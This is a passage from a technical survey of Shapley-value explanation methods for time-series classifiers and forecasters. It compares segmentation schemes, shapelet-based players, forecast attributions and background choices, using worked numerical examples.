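This puts the detail where the attributions are large, and unlike TimeSHAP's pruning it doesn't assume that the oldest steps matter least. But like pruning, it misses opposite effects that cancel within a window, because it never splits that window. The published pseudocode also compares δ with the window's signed value, so as written it would never split a window that strongly lowers the score. Anyone implementing it should use the absolute value instead.

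Nayebi and colleagues tested the three versions of WindowSHAP on deep learning models for patients with traumatic brain injuries and for critical care patients in general. They report better explanations than KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP on two measures based on changing the inputs with high attributions. But in Kim and Park's deletion test on four other datasets, TimeSHAP did better than WindowSHAP on three, and WindowSHAP did better only on the electricity transformer data.

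### Do boundaries found in the data help?

Dynamic WindowSHAP queries the model to decide where to cut. A cheaper idea is to look for changes in the series itself, on the assumption that a stretch with steady behaviour makes a natural unit. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared seven algorithms of this kind with equal-length segments:

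| Method | Where the boundaries go |
|---|---|
| Equal length | At regular intervals |
| ClaSP | Where a classifier can best tell the two sides apart |
| Information gain | Where a split most reduces entropy, a measure of disorder |
| Greedy Gaussian | Where separate normal distributions fit the segments best |
| NNSegment | Where adjacent short stretches have different closest matches |
| Binary segmentation | At the biggest change, then at the biggest change within each part |
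| Bottom-up | Wherever boundaries remain after merging many short segments |
| Kernel change point detection | Where the average shifts after a mathematical transformation of the data |

The experiments used five classification datasets. Three record movement: a hand drawing or pointing an imitation gun (150 time points), a hand making gestures (315 points on three axes), and eight body positions during an overhead press (161 points). The fourth contains electrical signals from eye movements (1,250 points in two channels), and the fifth contains the brightness of stars measured by NASA's Kepler mission (4,767 points).

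For each dataset, Papadeas and colleagues explained four classifiers. ResNet is a deep convolutional network. MiniRocket passes the series through many small filters and feeds the results to a linear classifier. QUANT and a random forest both use decision trees. They then scored the attributions by corrupting or swapping the highest-ranked time points and measuring how the prediction changed.

For most combinations of dataset and classifier, the choice of segmentation made almost no difference to these scores. Equal-length segments did as well as the alternatives or better, and don't require running a segmentation algorithm. Papadeas and colleagues attribute this mainly to the algorithms often producing very similar segments.

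They also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the segmentation method. This is plausible, because the number of segments limits how precisely an explanation can locate anything in the series. But the results they present compare segmentation methods, backgrounds and ways of scoring, without systematically varying the number of segments. The evidence for using segments of equal length is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how many segments to use.

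The clearest exception was ResNet on the star data, where binary segmentation, information gain and greedy Gaussian produced segments of very uneven length. They did worse than the other methods when the test replaced important points with random noise drawn to match the whole dataset and the explainer used a background of zeros. They did better when the test replaced the points with the overall mean, especially with an average background. On the measure that swaps in values from another class, most of the methods scored about the same. Because the ranking changes with the scoring method, it's hard to call any of these segmentations better.

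Using zeros or the average training series as the background also usually made little difference. The main exceptions involved MiniRocket on the gun and overhead-press data. The average background scored better on the class-swapping measure for both datasets. On the corruption measure, zeros scored better for the gun data, while the better background for the press data depended on the replacement values used.

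Papadeas and colleagues recommend the average when the difference is substantial, because a series of zeros may not resemble anything in the real data. I find that argument more convincing than the scores, which don't agree. In preliminary tests they also tried a background of several randomly chosen training series, which improved the results slightly but took much more computation.

### Dividing by length

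Methods with different players are easier to compare if every time step has its own value. One way to do this is to copy a segment's value to each of its steps. Suppose a two-step segment has a value of 0.2 and a twenty-step segment has a value of 0.4. Each step in the short segment then gets 0.2 and each step in the long one gets 0.4, so the long segment's steps rank higher. Copying also increases the sum of the values from 0.6 to 8.4.

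Papadeas and colleagues instead divide each segment's value by its length:

attribution of a step = φ_S / |S|

where φ_S is the segment's Shapley value and |S| is the number of steps in it. In the example, the steps get 0.1 and 0.02. The total is 0.6 again, and the order is reversed. Papadeas and colleagues present this as a new technique, but WindowSHAP had already used the same division. What they add is a measurement of how much it matters.

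The correction improved the scores in the vast majority of cases. The improvement was largest for ClaSP, binary segmentation, greedy Gaussian and information gain, and for the eye-movement and star datasets, where segment lengths varied most. The correction made almost no difference for equal-length segments, because dividing every value by the same number does not change the ranking.

It makes sense that the correction helps in these tests, because they remove a set number of time points at a time, so the effect per point matters. But a doctor who wants to know which part of a recording mattered most can read that directly from the undivided segment values. Dividing a segment's value by its length also doesn't show where in the segment the effect came from. If one spike in a twenty-step segment caused the whole 0.4, the formula still gives the spike 0.02.

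### Grouping variables and time together

The segmentation study left open how to treat several variables that change together. Kim and Park's GroupSegment-SHAP first groups the variables and then divides the time axis separately for each group. For example, one player might combine share trading volume and an index of expected volatility over the last five days.

The method groups variables using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect relationships that a correlation coefficient misses. For each variable, HSIC compares every pair of observations to see how similar they are. HSIC is high for two variables if pairs that are similar in one also tend to be similar in the other. A clustering algorithm then groups strongly related variables. The method does this once, on the training data.

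The time boundaries come from each series that the user wants to explain. At every possible split, the method calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), whose square is

MMD² = average similarity within the left part + average similarity within the right part − 2 × average similarity between the parts

The value at a possible cut is large when the observations on each side resemble one another more than those on the other side. If the largest value exceeds what randomly reshuffling the data would normally produce, the method cuts there and repeats the search in both parts. A minimum length and a maximum number of segments prevent it from cutting the series into tiny pieces.

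Kim and Park tested the two steps separately on the electricity transformer data, again with their deletion test, in which a higher score is better. The fixed windows in this test matched the number of segments that MMD found:

| Variables | Time boundaries | Deletion score | Average number of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by HSIC | MMD | 25.86 | 23.84 |
| Grouped by HSIC | Fixed | 23.25 | 23.84 |
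| Separate | Fixed | 20.79 | 41.41 |
| Separate | MMD | 18.15 | 41.41 |

Grouping the variables helped with both fixed and MMD boundaries. The MMD boundaries beat fixed ones when the variables were grouped but did worse when they were separate. This fits the finding that boundaries detected in the data often bring little benefit on their own. The gain from grouping doesn't seem to come just from having fewer players, because HSIC groups beat the same number of random groups on all four of Kim and Park's datasets.

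The groups aren't always easy to interpret. For the stock index, HSIC put the two moving averages together, as one would expect. But it separated the day's highest price from the opening, lowest and closing prices, and paired the dollar's exchange rate with the price of oil. These groups describe statistical dependence in the training data, so their members don't necessarily have a common cause, and the model doesn't necessarily use them together.

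Relationships between variables can also change over time. Kim and Park created artificial data with such changes and tried regrouping the variables within each segment. The overlap with the correct cells rose from 0.531 to 0.545, a small gain compared with the spread of the results, and the explanation took 1.7 times as long.

### Learned shapes as players

Change detection finds places where the data differ, but those places need not matter for the classification. ShapeX, the method of Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, instead builds its players around shapelets, which are short characteristic shapes that help to distinguish the classes. It works in four steps:

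1. Learn a small set of shapelets from labelled training series. The training rewards shapes that help to predict the label, resemble real stretches of data and differ from one another.
2. Slide each shapelet along the series to be explained and record how well it matches at each time step, relative to the other shapelets.
3. Make a segment from the time steps where a shapelet's match exceeds a threshold.
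4. Estimate the segments' Shapley values by querying the black-box model. To remove a segment, draw a straight line between the values at its two ends.

The straight line avoids the sudden jumps that a block of zeros or averages can create. Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on ECG recordings in which experts had marked the important parts. They scored how well the attributions ranked the marked time steps above the others, with a perfect score of 1. When explaining a transformer, ShapeX scored 0.723, compared with 0.660 for the best of seven other explainers. Replacing the straight line with zeros lowered the score to 0.709. Removing the training goal that makes shapelets resemble real data lowered it to 0.240, so the method depends heavily on learning good shapes.

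Huang and colleagues also replaced the learned segments with equal-length ones on two real datasets, and the explanations became clearly worse. None of the eight methods in the segmentation study used class labels to place boundaries, which may explain why its results seem to differ. Placing boundaries around the shapes that distinguish the classes seems to help more than placing them where the series changes.

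It also risks missing what the black-box model relies on, because the shapelets come from the true labels and the model isn't used until the last step. If the model relies on a recording artefact at the end of the series, for example, there may be no segment that matches it. As in the fraud study, agreement with experts doesn't rule this out.

### ShapeX's shortcut

The number of coalitions still doubles with each added segment, so for each segment, ShapeX considers only coalitions of other segments that are directly or indirectly connected to it in time. It then averages the changes in the model's output over the sampled coalitions. Huang and colleagues say this restriction makes the work for each segment proportional to the number of segments.

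The results are not Shapley values in general. Suppose there are three consecutive segments and the score is x1·x3. The Shapley values are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. One way to apply the restriction is to allow only coalitions that form an unbroken run with the segment in question. Segment 1 can then join an empty window, segment 2, or segments 2 and 3. It changes the score only in the last case, so its average contribution is 1/3. Segment 3 also gets 1/3, so the values add up to 2/3, although the full score is 1. If only immediate neighbours counted, segments 1 and 3 would both get 0.

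Shapley's formula gives equal total weight to each size of coalition, not to each coalition. For the score x1·x2·x3, a plain average over the four coalitions that a step can join, known as the Banzhaf value, gives each step 1/4, which again adds up to 3/4. An explainer that samples coalitions therefore has to draw the sizes in the right proportions, even when it leaves none out.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their estimate only approximates the effect over all coalitions. It should work well if distant segments don't interact in the model. Jullum and colleagues similarly note that two earlier shortcuts aren't generally applicable because they assume that the inputs' contributions follow the structure of a graph.

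In two of the four artificial datasets that Huang and colleagues used, the class depends on how many times a shape appears, so distant copies can easily interact. ShapeX still had the best overall ranking score on both. The shortcut may be good enough to find the important segments, but I wouldn't rely much on the exact size of their attributions.

### The same shape in a different context

A spike in heart rate can mean one thing during exercise and another at rest. Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues (2026), in *CoLaX*, extend ShapeX to take account of this when choosing the segments. Their method summarises the whole series and uses the summary to give each learned shape a weight. The strength of a match at time t becomes

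adjusted match = w × A × (1 + α·c)

where A is the original match, w is the weight of the shape in this particular series, c measures how clearly the surroundings of time t fit one of several learned background patterns, and α controls how much c matters. Stretches where the adjusted match exceeds a threshold become the players.

The context affects only which segments become players. Their values come from the black-box model, which reads the whole series and can respond to the context in its own way. CoLaX also defines the values by the full Shapley formula over its segments, whereas ShapeX restricts the formula to connected segments.

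On the four artificial datasets, CoLaX's ranking score was on average 30% higher than that of the strongest alternative. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the series-specific weights with one fixed set and removed the context part of the method, the average score fell from 0.888 to 0.637. Adapting to each series therefore seems to matter. However, the inserted shapes in these datasets vary in number, type and height, and Huang and colleagues don't describe deliberately changing the background trend, so the datasets test context less directly than the heart-rate example suggests.

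The improvement on the ECG data was small, from 0.723 to 0.741, and ShapeX did better on two other measures of agreement with the experts' marks.

CoLaX leaves everything outside its chosen segments unchanged in every query. The attributions therefore add up to the actual score minus the score with all the chosen segments smoothed out, and the rest of the series always receives zero. A user can check with a single query whether the model's score for the predicted class stays high when all the segments are smoothed out. If it does, the model must be relying on something other than those segments.

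## How is a forecast over several future steps explained?

A forecaster returns a series rather than the single score a fraud model returns, and each step of that series can be treated as a separate payoff. The Jena model takes 336 cells as input and predicts 24 hours, so a full explanation with cells as players contains 336 × 24 = 8,064 attributions. Computing them takes no more queries than computing the attributions for a single hour, because each query returns all 24 predictions. The difficulty is summarizing so many numbers in a form a person can read.

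The inputs also differ. They usually include past values of the variable being forecast, and often nothing else. An explainer can treat these values together as one player, or split them into lags, where lag 1 is the latest value and lag 2 the one before it. It can also group them into blocks of time; *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses four. Some models also take future inputs that are known in advance, such as holidays or planned discounts.

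### Linear forecasts

An autoregressive model predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent values. Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, give the exact Shapley value of each lag in such a model:

attribution = coefficient × (actual value − background value)

The proof is that restoring a lag changes the prediction by this amount no matter which other lags are present, so the average change over all orders is the same amount.

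Suppose the model is

next value = 0.6·latest + 0.3·previous

and the latest value is 10, the previous value is 20 and the background is 12 for both. The forecast is 12 and the reference is 10.8. The latest value gets 0.6 × (10 − 12) = −1.2, and the previous value gets 0.3 × (20 − 12) = +2.4. Although the latest value has the larger coefficient, it gets the smaller attribution because it is closer to the background.

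To forecast a second step, the model applies the same rule again, using its first forecast as the latest value. Substituting the first forecast gives 0.66·latest + 0.18·previous, and we can continue in the same way:

| Steps ahead | Weights (latest, previous) | Forecast | Reference | Attribution of latest | Attribution of previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.3 | 12 | 10.8 | −1.2 | +2.4 |
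| 2 | 0.66, 0.18 | 10.2 | 10.08 | −1.32 | +1.44 |
| 3 | 0.576, 0.198 | 9.72 | 9.288 | −1.152 | +1.584 |

The latest value has more effect on the second step than on the first, because it acts both directly and through the first forecast. At the second step, the two attributions nearly cancel, so the forecast is only 0.12 above its reference.

The reference also changes between steps. From the first step to the second, the forecast falls by 1.8, of which 1.08 is a fall in the sum of the attributions and 0.72 is a fall in the reference. The attributions therefore explain how far the forecast at each step is from that step's reference, which is not quite the same as explaining why the forecast changes over time.

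An explainer also has to rerun the whole chain of forecasts for each coalition to avoid the frozen-history problem. If it treated the first forecast as an ordinary input to the second, that input would get zero because it equals 12, the same as the background. The latest value would get 0.3 × (10 − 12) = −0.6, and the previous value would get zero because it is no longer one of the two lags.

Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *shapr*, present an R package with a function for explaining forecasts, and demonstrate it on a two-lag model of daily temperature. The reference is the series average of 15.3. For a forecast made after two cold days, the attributions are:

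| Days ahead | Latest day | Day before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.98 | −4.67 |
| 2 | −5.62 | −4.37 |
| 3 | −5.28 | −4.10 |

Both cold days pull the forecast down, and their effect fades by about 6% a day as the forecast returns towards the average. These values needn't equal the coefficient times the distance from the background, because the package replaces a removed lag with values that are likely given the other lag. In a second model that also uses wind speed, averaging the attributions over both forecast days would hide how they change. The attribution of wind speed doubles from −1.05 on the first day to −2.11 on the second, while that of past temperatures shrinks slightly.

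Villani and colleagues extend their formula to moving-average models and to combinations of the two types, with several series and external variables. A moving-average model predicts from past shocks, the parts of earlier values that it failed to predict. The derivation replaces each shock with the difference between two successive values, which is only correct if the model always predicted no change. For a model with a coefficient of 0.5 on the latest shock, this substitution gives the last two values weights of 0.5 and −0.5, whereas calculating the shocks from the model itself gives weights of 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on for all past values. The formula is still weight times distance, but it needs the weights calculated from the model's own shocks.

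### One reading in several forecasts

A model that makes a new forecast every day uses overlapping windows of data, so each reading contributes to several forecasts. Villani and colleagues add up a reading's attributions over all the windows that contain it, and call this event detection. In the two-lag model, the reading of 10 gets −1.2 when it is the latest value. A day later, it is the previous value and gets 0.3 × (10 − 12) = −0.6, so its total is −1.8. Because Shapley values are additive, this total is the reading's Shapley value for the sum of the two forecasts.

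The total differs from that of a two-step forecast, where the same reading gets attributions of −1.2 and −1.32. On the second day, the model uses an actual new reading instead of its own first forecast, so the old reading has less influence.

Villani and colleagues tried event detection on a household's electricity use, using an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a common recurrent model) with windows of ten time steps. One surge in the target coincided with a rise in the total for one room's meter, and a later surge coincided with a rise in the total for another meter. One would hope to see this pattern when appliances are switched on. But as with TimeSHAP's merged events, opposite effects can cancel in the total.

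### Fixing the past step by step

Time Consistent SHAP, which Villani and colleagues also propose, comes from the theory of games that unfold over time. In those games, a schedule of payments gives players a reason not to leave a coalition halfway through. The forecasting version treats features as players and explains successively shorter parts of the window:

1. Calculate each feature's Shapley value for the whole window, keeping or removing its entire history at once.
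2. Fix the oldest time step at its actual values and calculate the features' Shapley values for the rest of the window. Then fix the two oldest steps, and so on.
3. Attribute to each feature at each time step the amount by which the feature's value falls when that step becomes fixed.

With W time steps and N features, there are W·2^N coalitions instead of 2^(W·N). For the Jena window, this means 393,216 instead of about 10¹⁰¹.

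The drawback of this saving is that the method no longer averages over different orders in time. With only one variable, it amounts to restoring the time steps once, from oldest to newest. In the toy model from the first section, 0.1 + 0.2·x3 + 0.6·x1·x3, this gives attributions of 0, 0 and 0.8 instead of 0.3, 0 and 0.5, because the latest step gets all the credit for the joint effect. In a linear model the order makes no difference, so both methods give the same attributions.

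On the electricity data, Villani and colleagues found a "striking difference" between Time Consistent SHAP and KernelSHAP with cells as players. The Time Consistent values covered a wider range and had sharper spikes, especially in the more distant past. The two methods also generally disagreed about which predictions had larger attributions. Villani and colleagues describe these differences in words and plots but don't measure them.

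Part of the difference may come from comparing different quantities. The attributions from both methods should add up to the prediction minus the reference, yet Villani and colleagues expect the sums to differ. They also interpret the value at the oldest time step as a feature's overall importance to the prediction. That interpretation fits the sub-window values from step 2 of the procedure, not the differences from step 3. A value that covers many time steps will tend to be larger than a value for one.

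### Explaining a stand-in model

A sales planner may prefer an explanation in terms of last year's sales or a discount to one in terms of 50 separate lags. TsSHAP, the method of Raykar, Jati and colleagues (2023), in *TsSHAP*, provides this by training a second model to imitate the forecaster:

1. Run the forecaster at many points in the past and collect its forecasts. Classical models have to be refitted each time, while a trained neural network can usually stay as it is.
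2. Describe each date with features that a person can understand, such as earlier values, the value one season ago, the average or maximum of recent values, the day of the week, holidays and the trend.
3. Train XGBoost, a model made of many decision trees, to predict the forecaster's output from these features.
4. Calculate the features' Shapley values with TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models.

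TsSHAP can explain the forecast for one future date, the forecast for a period such as the next four weeks, or the forecaster's behaviour in general. Raykar and colleagues tested it on forecasters whose workings are known. It gave most of the credit to the value from 52 weeks earlier when the model simply repeated that value, and to the mean of the last six values when the model used that mean as its forecast.

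The attributions describe the stand-in, so they are only useful if it imitates the forecaster well. On daily sales of jeans, the stand-in's forecasts differed from the forecaster's by an average of 2% for a model that repeats the last value, 12% for the six-value average and 16% for exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight. The error generally grew with the forecaster's complexity, which is a serious limitation because complex forecasters most need explaining.

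The stand-in also predicts one step at a time, using its earlier forecasts as inputs. When it predicts two steps ahead, the feature "yesterday's sales" is therefore the first forecast rather than a real observation. TreeSHAP can credit this feature but doesn't trace the credit back to the data behind the first forecast. As in the two-lag example, an older value that affects the prediction only through the first forecast gets no attribution.

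Raykar and colleagues measure faithfulness by perturbing the series and correlating the change in the forecast with the change in the sum of the attributions. The six-value average scored highest, at about 0.65 for single dates. But the attributions sum to the stand-in's forecast minus its reference, however the credit is divided among the features. For single dates, the measure therefore mostly shows how well the stand-in follows the forecaster.

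### One number for the whole horizon

ShapTime avoids producing a large number of attributions by merging the inputs and the outputs. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Time Series Forecasting* (Zhang, 2024) divides the series into equal segments called super-times and recommends no more than 10 or 11 of them, so that every coalition can be evaluated. ShapTime removes a segment by joining the remaining ones together. The payoff is the average of the model's predictions.

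By additivity, an input's attribution for the average forecast is the average of its attributions for the individual steps. In the two-lag model, averaging over the first two steps gives attributions of −1.26 for the latest value and +1.92 for the previous one. These averages don't determine the attributions for each step, so an input that raises the morning's forecast and lowers the evening's may appear to have no effect.

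It is also somewhat unclear what ShapTime's payoff measures. In Zhang's pseudocode, it is the sum of the model's outputs for the joined segments divided by their length. If the model returns one prediction for each row of data, the payoff is the average prediction over the periods being scored. A segment with high predictions would then get a high attribution even if it had no influence on later values. This could help explain why the last segment ranked first for gold and Tesla share prices, if those prices were rising.

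Zhang also used the attributions to change the training data, replacing the least important segments with the most important ones and retraining the models. The original paper, *ShapTime* (2023), reports average improvements of 18% for tree-based models, 20% for recurrent networks and 35% for recurrent networks that read the series in both directions. These gains would be better evidence for the attributions if the paper had compared them with the results of replacing segments at random.

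### Small changes instead of removal

*PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025) changes the input slightly and measures how the forecast responds, instead of using Shapley values. It raises or lowers a reading by 1%, 5% or 10% and changes neighbouring readings by smaller amounts to keep the series smooth. It then divides the change in the forecast by the size of the change in the input, and averages the results. The user can choose which property of the forecast to examine, such as its maximum, its trend or its value at a certain step.

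If we change one reading at a time in the two-lag model, PAX-TS without smoothing gives 0.6 for the latest value and 0.3 for the previous one. The Shapley values were −1.2 and +2.4, which rank the two readings in the opposite order of importance. PAX-TS shows how the forecast would change if a reading were slightly higher, while the Shapley value shows how much the actual reading moved the forecast away from the reference. The first might help a shop manager decide what to change, and the second might help explain why a forecast is unusual.

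With these settings, PAX-TS needs six changed inputs per time step, so the computation it requires grows in proportion to the window's length. But because it changes only one place at a time, it can miss information that two readings share, as can removing single time steps.

Repeating the procedure for every input step produces a grid of input steps against forecast steps. Kreuzer and colleagues made such grids for six forecasting models on ten datasets, with 20 steps of input and 20 of forecast. On monthly rainfall in Mumbai, the most accurate model's grid had diagonal stripes linking months that were a whole number of years apart. A less accurate model relied mostly on the last month. Across all 60 grids, they found these patterns:

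| Pattern in the grid | Number of grids | Average error (1 = repeating the last value) |
|---|---|---|
| Regions of positive and negative influence | 5 | 0.29 |
| Diagonals across the whole window | 12 | 0.42 |
| Diagonals over the last season only | 6 | 0.46 |
| Other | 5 | 0.71 |
| Influence from the last step only | 24 | 0.96 |
| Almost entirely positive or almost entirely negative | 8 | 0.97 |

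Kreuzer and colleagues treat the patterns as signs of good or bad performance, but some of the differences probably come from the datasets. On exchange rates, none of the models did much better than repeating the last value, so relying on that value may be the best a model can do.

The PAX-TS paper compares the method with ShapTime on a financial series and finds similar importance scores when PAX-TS examines the mean of the forecast. It points out that ShapTime can't explain other properties of the forecast, such as the maximum. This limitation comes from ShapTime's payoff; another Shapley explainer could use the maximum or the trend as its payoff.

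### Crediting inputs with accuracy

TempShap defines a separate game for every future step, so it keeps the detail that ShapTime loses by averaging. The players are cells, the background is the training averages, and the payoff is the negative squared error.

We can calculate these attributions for the first step of the two-lag model. The forecast is 12 and the reference is 10.8, but the attributions depend on what happens next:

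| Actual next value | Squared error with neither input | Squared error with both inputs | Attribution of latest | Attribution of previous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.04 | 1 | +0.96 | −1.92 |
| 14 | 10.24 | 4 | −6.24 | +12.48 |

The previous value pushes the forecast up in both cases, which makes the forecast more accurate if the actual value turns out to be 14 and less accurate if it is 11. Zhao and colleagues call TempShap retrospective because its attributions depend on the outcome. It can help investigate a bad forecast from last week, but it can't help with this morning's forecast until the actual values arrive.

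For a linear forecaster, there is a simple relationship between the two kinds of attribution:

error attribution = prediction attribution × (error with no inputs + error with all inputs)

where the error is the actual value minus the forecast. If the actual value is 14, the errors are 3.2 and 2, and the latest value gets −1.2 × 5.2 = −6.24. Every input has the same multiplier. Both payoffs therefore rank the inputs to a single forecast in the same order by size, and the outcome affects only the signs and the scale.

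Something similar seems to hold for more complex models. Zhao and colleagues tested an LSTM, a transformer model and a linear forecaster called DLinear on three datasets (the Jena climate, an electricity transformer and exchange rates). Using the prediction as the payoff instead of the error moved the average position of the important inputs by at most 0.3 time steps and changed the top-ranked feature in only one of the nine cases. Someone who only wants to know when the important inputs occurred could therefore use the prediction without waiting for the outcome.

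Squaring the error creates interactions between pairs of inputs, even if the forecaster is linear. TempShap's paired orders still give exact values for a linear forecaster, because no interaction involves more than two inputs. For DLinear on the Jena data, one pair of orders matched the reference values, while two unrelated orders left a relative error of 67%. The LSTM had a relative error of 22% with one pair and 4% with 32 pairs, which take 21,568 queries per window. For the transformer on exchange rates, the error was still 36% after 32 pairs, so its values for single cells remain uncertain.

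An error-based payoff can also summarise a model's behaviour over many forecasts. *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado, 2026) takes the average reduction in squared error over a test set of one-step-ahead forecasts and divides it among the lags. By additivity, each lag's share is the average of its error attributions for the separate forecasts. In a test on an artificial series, where each value is 0.4 times the previous value minus 0.5 times the value three steps back, plus noise, lags 1 and 3 had the highest relevance for both a linear model and an LSTM.

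### Profiles over lag and horizon

TempShap condenses its attributions into two profiles. The first shows when a feature matters by averaging the absolute values of its attributions at each input step, over all windows and future steps. The second shows how far ahead the feature matters by averaging them at each future step. Taking absolute values prevents helpful and harmful effects from cancelling out, but the profiles then don't distinguish between the two.

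Zhao and colleagues tested the profiles on artificial data with eight features and 24 input steps, numbered from 0 for the oldest. Only two features helped predict the target, one at steps 8 to 11 and the other at steps 16 to 19. TempShap's profiles for an LSTM had centres of 9.7 and 17.0, compared with the true centres of 9.5 and 17.5. The two features also ranked first and second in importance. In another test, the signal became 15% weaker with each future step, and the horizon profile followed this decline.

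The researchers also created a much smaller problem, with two features and six input steps, where they could evaluate all 4,096 coalitions. The exact Shapley values and TempShap's estimates both had a centre of 2.54, close to the true 2.5. These tests are more informative than agreement with experts, since the researchers knew where the useful information was. But the LSTM may not have learned to use that information perfectly, so a small difference from the true centre may come from the model instead of the explainer.

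Zhao and colleagues then compared several methods on a similar problem, with true centres of 9 and 17:

| Method | What gets an attribution | Estimated centres | Model evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempShap | Cell | 9.4 and 16.4 | 111,000 | 0.5 s |
| PAX-TS | Cell | 9.4 and 15.2 | 111,000 | 0.7 s |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | Group of features over a segment | 13.0 and 11.5 | 800 | 64.2 s |
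| WindowSHAP | All features over a segment | None | 25,000 | 0.2 s |

TempShap located the second signal more accurately than PAX-TS with the same amount of computation. GroupSegment-SHAP needed few model evaluations but took a long time to find its groups.

The comparison with the segment-based methods is less fair. GroupSegment-SHAP detects changes over time, which the artificial data lack, and its groups are meant to combine related features, which this test requires separating. Zhao and colleagues also ran WindowSHAP with all features merged in each segment. Nayebi and colleagues designed it with a single variable over a window as each player, so their version could have distinguished the two features. Kim and Park's artificial patterns favoured segments much as these favour cells. Zhao and colleagues ran separate experiments on duplicated inputs and deletion, where the choice of background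 also matters.

On the real datasets, the timing profiles were less distinct. Most were close to flat, with small departures that varied by dataset and model. The nine models had centres between 11.4 and 14.3, compared with 11.5 if all 24 input steps mattered equally. The centre is useful when the important inputs are close together, as in the artificial data, but here it gives little information about which hours or days mattered.

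The differences were clearer when the horizon varied. Zhao and colleagues ranked the features using the first future step, then the first two, and so on, and recorded how many steps it took to get close to the full-horizon ranking. On the electrical-transformer temperature data, two of the three models needed one step and the LSTM needed five. On the Jena climate data, DLinear needed two hours, the LSTM 16 and the transformer 17. For the LSTM and transformer on the Jena data, the features that matter most in the next few hours are therefore not a reliable guide to those that matter over the whole day.

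## What replaces the part of the series that is removed?

The attributions for the two-lag forecast in the previous section depend on its background of 12, and another user might have chosen a different one. Each is a coefficient times a distance from the background, so it's easy to try alternatives. The forecast is 12 in every row:

| Background (latest, previous) | Reference forecast | Attribution of latest | Attribution of previous |
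|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (0, 0) | 0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Average of 12 (12, 12) | 10.8 | −1.2 | +2.4 |
| Average of 15 (15, 15) | 13.5 | −3.0 | +1.5 |
| Usual values for those two weekdays (9, 21) | 11.7 | +0.6 | −0.3 |

The previous value has the larger attribution when the background is 12, but the latest value does when it is 15. The ranking changes at about 13.3, and adding a year of higher readings to the training data could be enough to change it. When the background is the usual values for those weekdays, both attributions are small and their signs are the reverse of those in the second row.

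All four rows are correct, but each explains how the forecast differs from a different reference. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, see the choice of reference as a way to ask a particular question. For example, someone refused a loan may want to hear only about things they can change, and a background that matches them in age and other fixed characteristics gives those characteristics zero attribution. Similarly, a sales planner could use the same weeks of last year as the background to find out why this year's forecast is different.

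### Zeros, averages and borrowed readings

Filling with zeros shows how the prediction differs from the one for a window of zeros. This comparison makes sense if zero means "no sales" or "no rain". For temperatures, the meaning of zero depends on the scale, since 0 °C is freezing and 0 °F is about −18 °C. If the developers have standardised the data so that every feature has an average of 0, filling with zeros is the same as filling with averages. This may be why *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark of Shapley explainers, lists TimeSHAP among the methods that fill with zeros, although Bento and colleagues define its background as the training averages. In the segmentation benchmark described earlier, the choice between zeros and averages usually made little difference.

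Replacing the removed part with training averages shows how the prediction differs from the one for a typical level. But it is often unusual for a series to stay at that level. Suppose the temperature swings between 10 degrees at night and 20 in the afternoon. Replacing the afternoon with the average of 15 creates a sudden drop, a few constant hours, and a sudden rise, at a time of day when 15 degrees may be rare. A weather model could treat this as a cold front, and a model that monitors machines could treat the flat stretch as a broken sensor.

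A made-up alarm shows how this can affect the attributions. It returns 1 if two consecutive readings differ by more than 5, and 0 otherwise. The readings are 20 and 24, and the background is 16. The alarm returns 0 for both the actual readings and the background. But when the explainer restores only the second reading, the window becomes 16 and 24, and the alarm returns 1. The Shapley values are therefore −0.5 for the first reading and +0.5 for the second. They add up to zero, as efficiency requires, but they come entirely from a jump that the explainer created.

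A third option, used by ShaTS, is to fill in the missing readings with values from other series, run the model once for each of those series, and average the predictions. Attributions are then measured from the average prediction, which can differ a lot from the prediction for average inputs. Suppose a model of electricity demand returns x², where x is the temperature's difference from its yearly average, because both heating and cooling use power. Suppose also that x is always 1 or −1, and is 1 today. Replacing x with its average of 0 gives today's temperature an attribution of 1, but using values from other series gives it an attribution of 0, because the predicted demand is the same every day.

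The average prediction also depends on whether the replacements for the missing readings all come from one donor. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two inputs that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and a model that multiplies them. The average prediction is 0.5 if both replacements come from the same donor, but 0.25 if they come from separate donors, because half the time separate donors pair a 0 with a 1, which never happens in the data.

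A stretch from a single donor keeps its natural shape, but it may not fit its surroundings. It can start at the wrong level or replace an afternoon with a night. Choosing donors from the same hour and season would help with the mismatch in time. *MotionBench-XAI* notes that in recordings of human movement, replacements that ignore the rest of the sequence can produce anatomically impossible motion.

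The remaining option is to generate values that are likely given the readings still present. This should avoid the jumps and the misplaced nights, but it changes what the attributions mean.

### A forecaster that repeats the latest value

Zeros, averages and randomly borrowed readings all ignore the values that remain. This is marginal removal. Conditional removal takes those values into account. For a coalition S, the two payoffs are

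marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

where f is the model, x_S are the actual values of the inputs in S, X_R are the random values of the rest, and E is the average over those random values. A constant background is the simplest kind of marginal removal.

The two payoffs are the same if the inputs are independent. Villani and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP assumes this independence, which is rare in time series.

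Consider a forecaster that simply repeats the latest value. The data are Gaussian with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9. The latest two readings are both 1, so the forecast is 1 and the reference is 0. If we know only one of the readings, our best estimate of the other is 0.9. This gives the following payoffs:

| Readings present | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff |
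|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Latest only | 1 | 1 |
| Previous only | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

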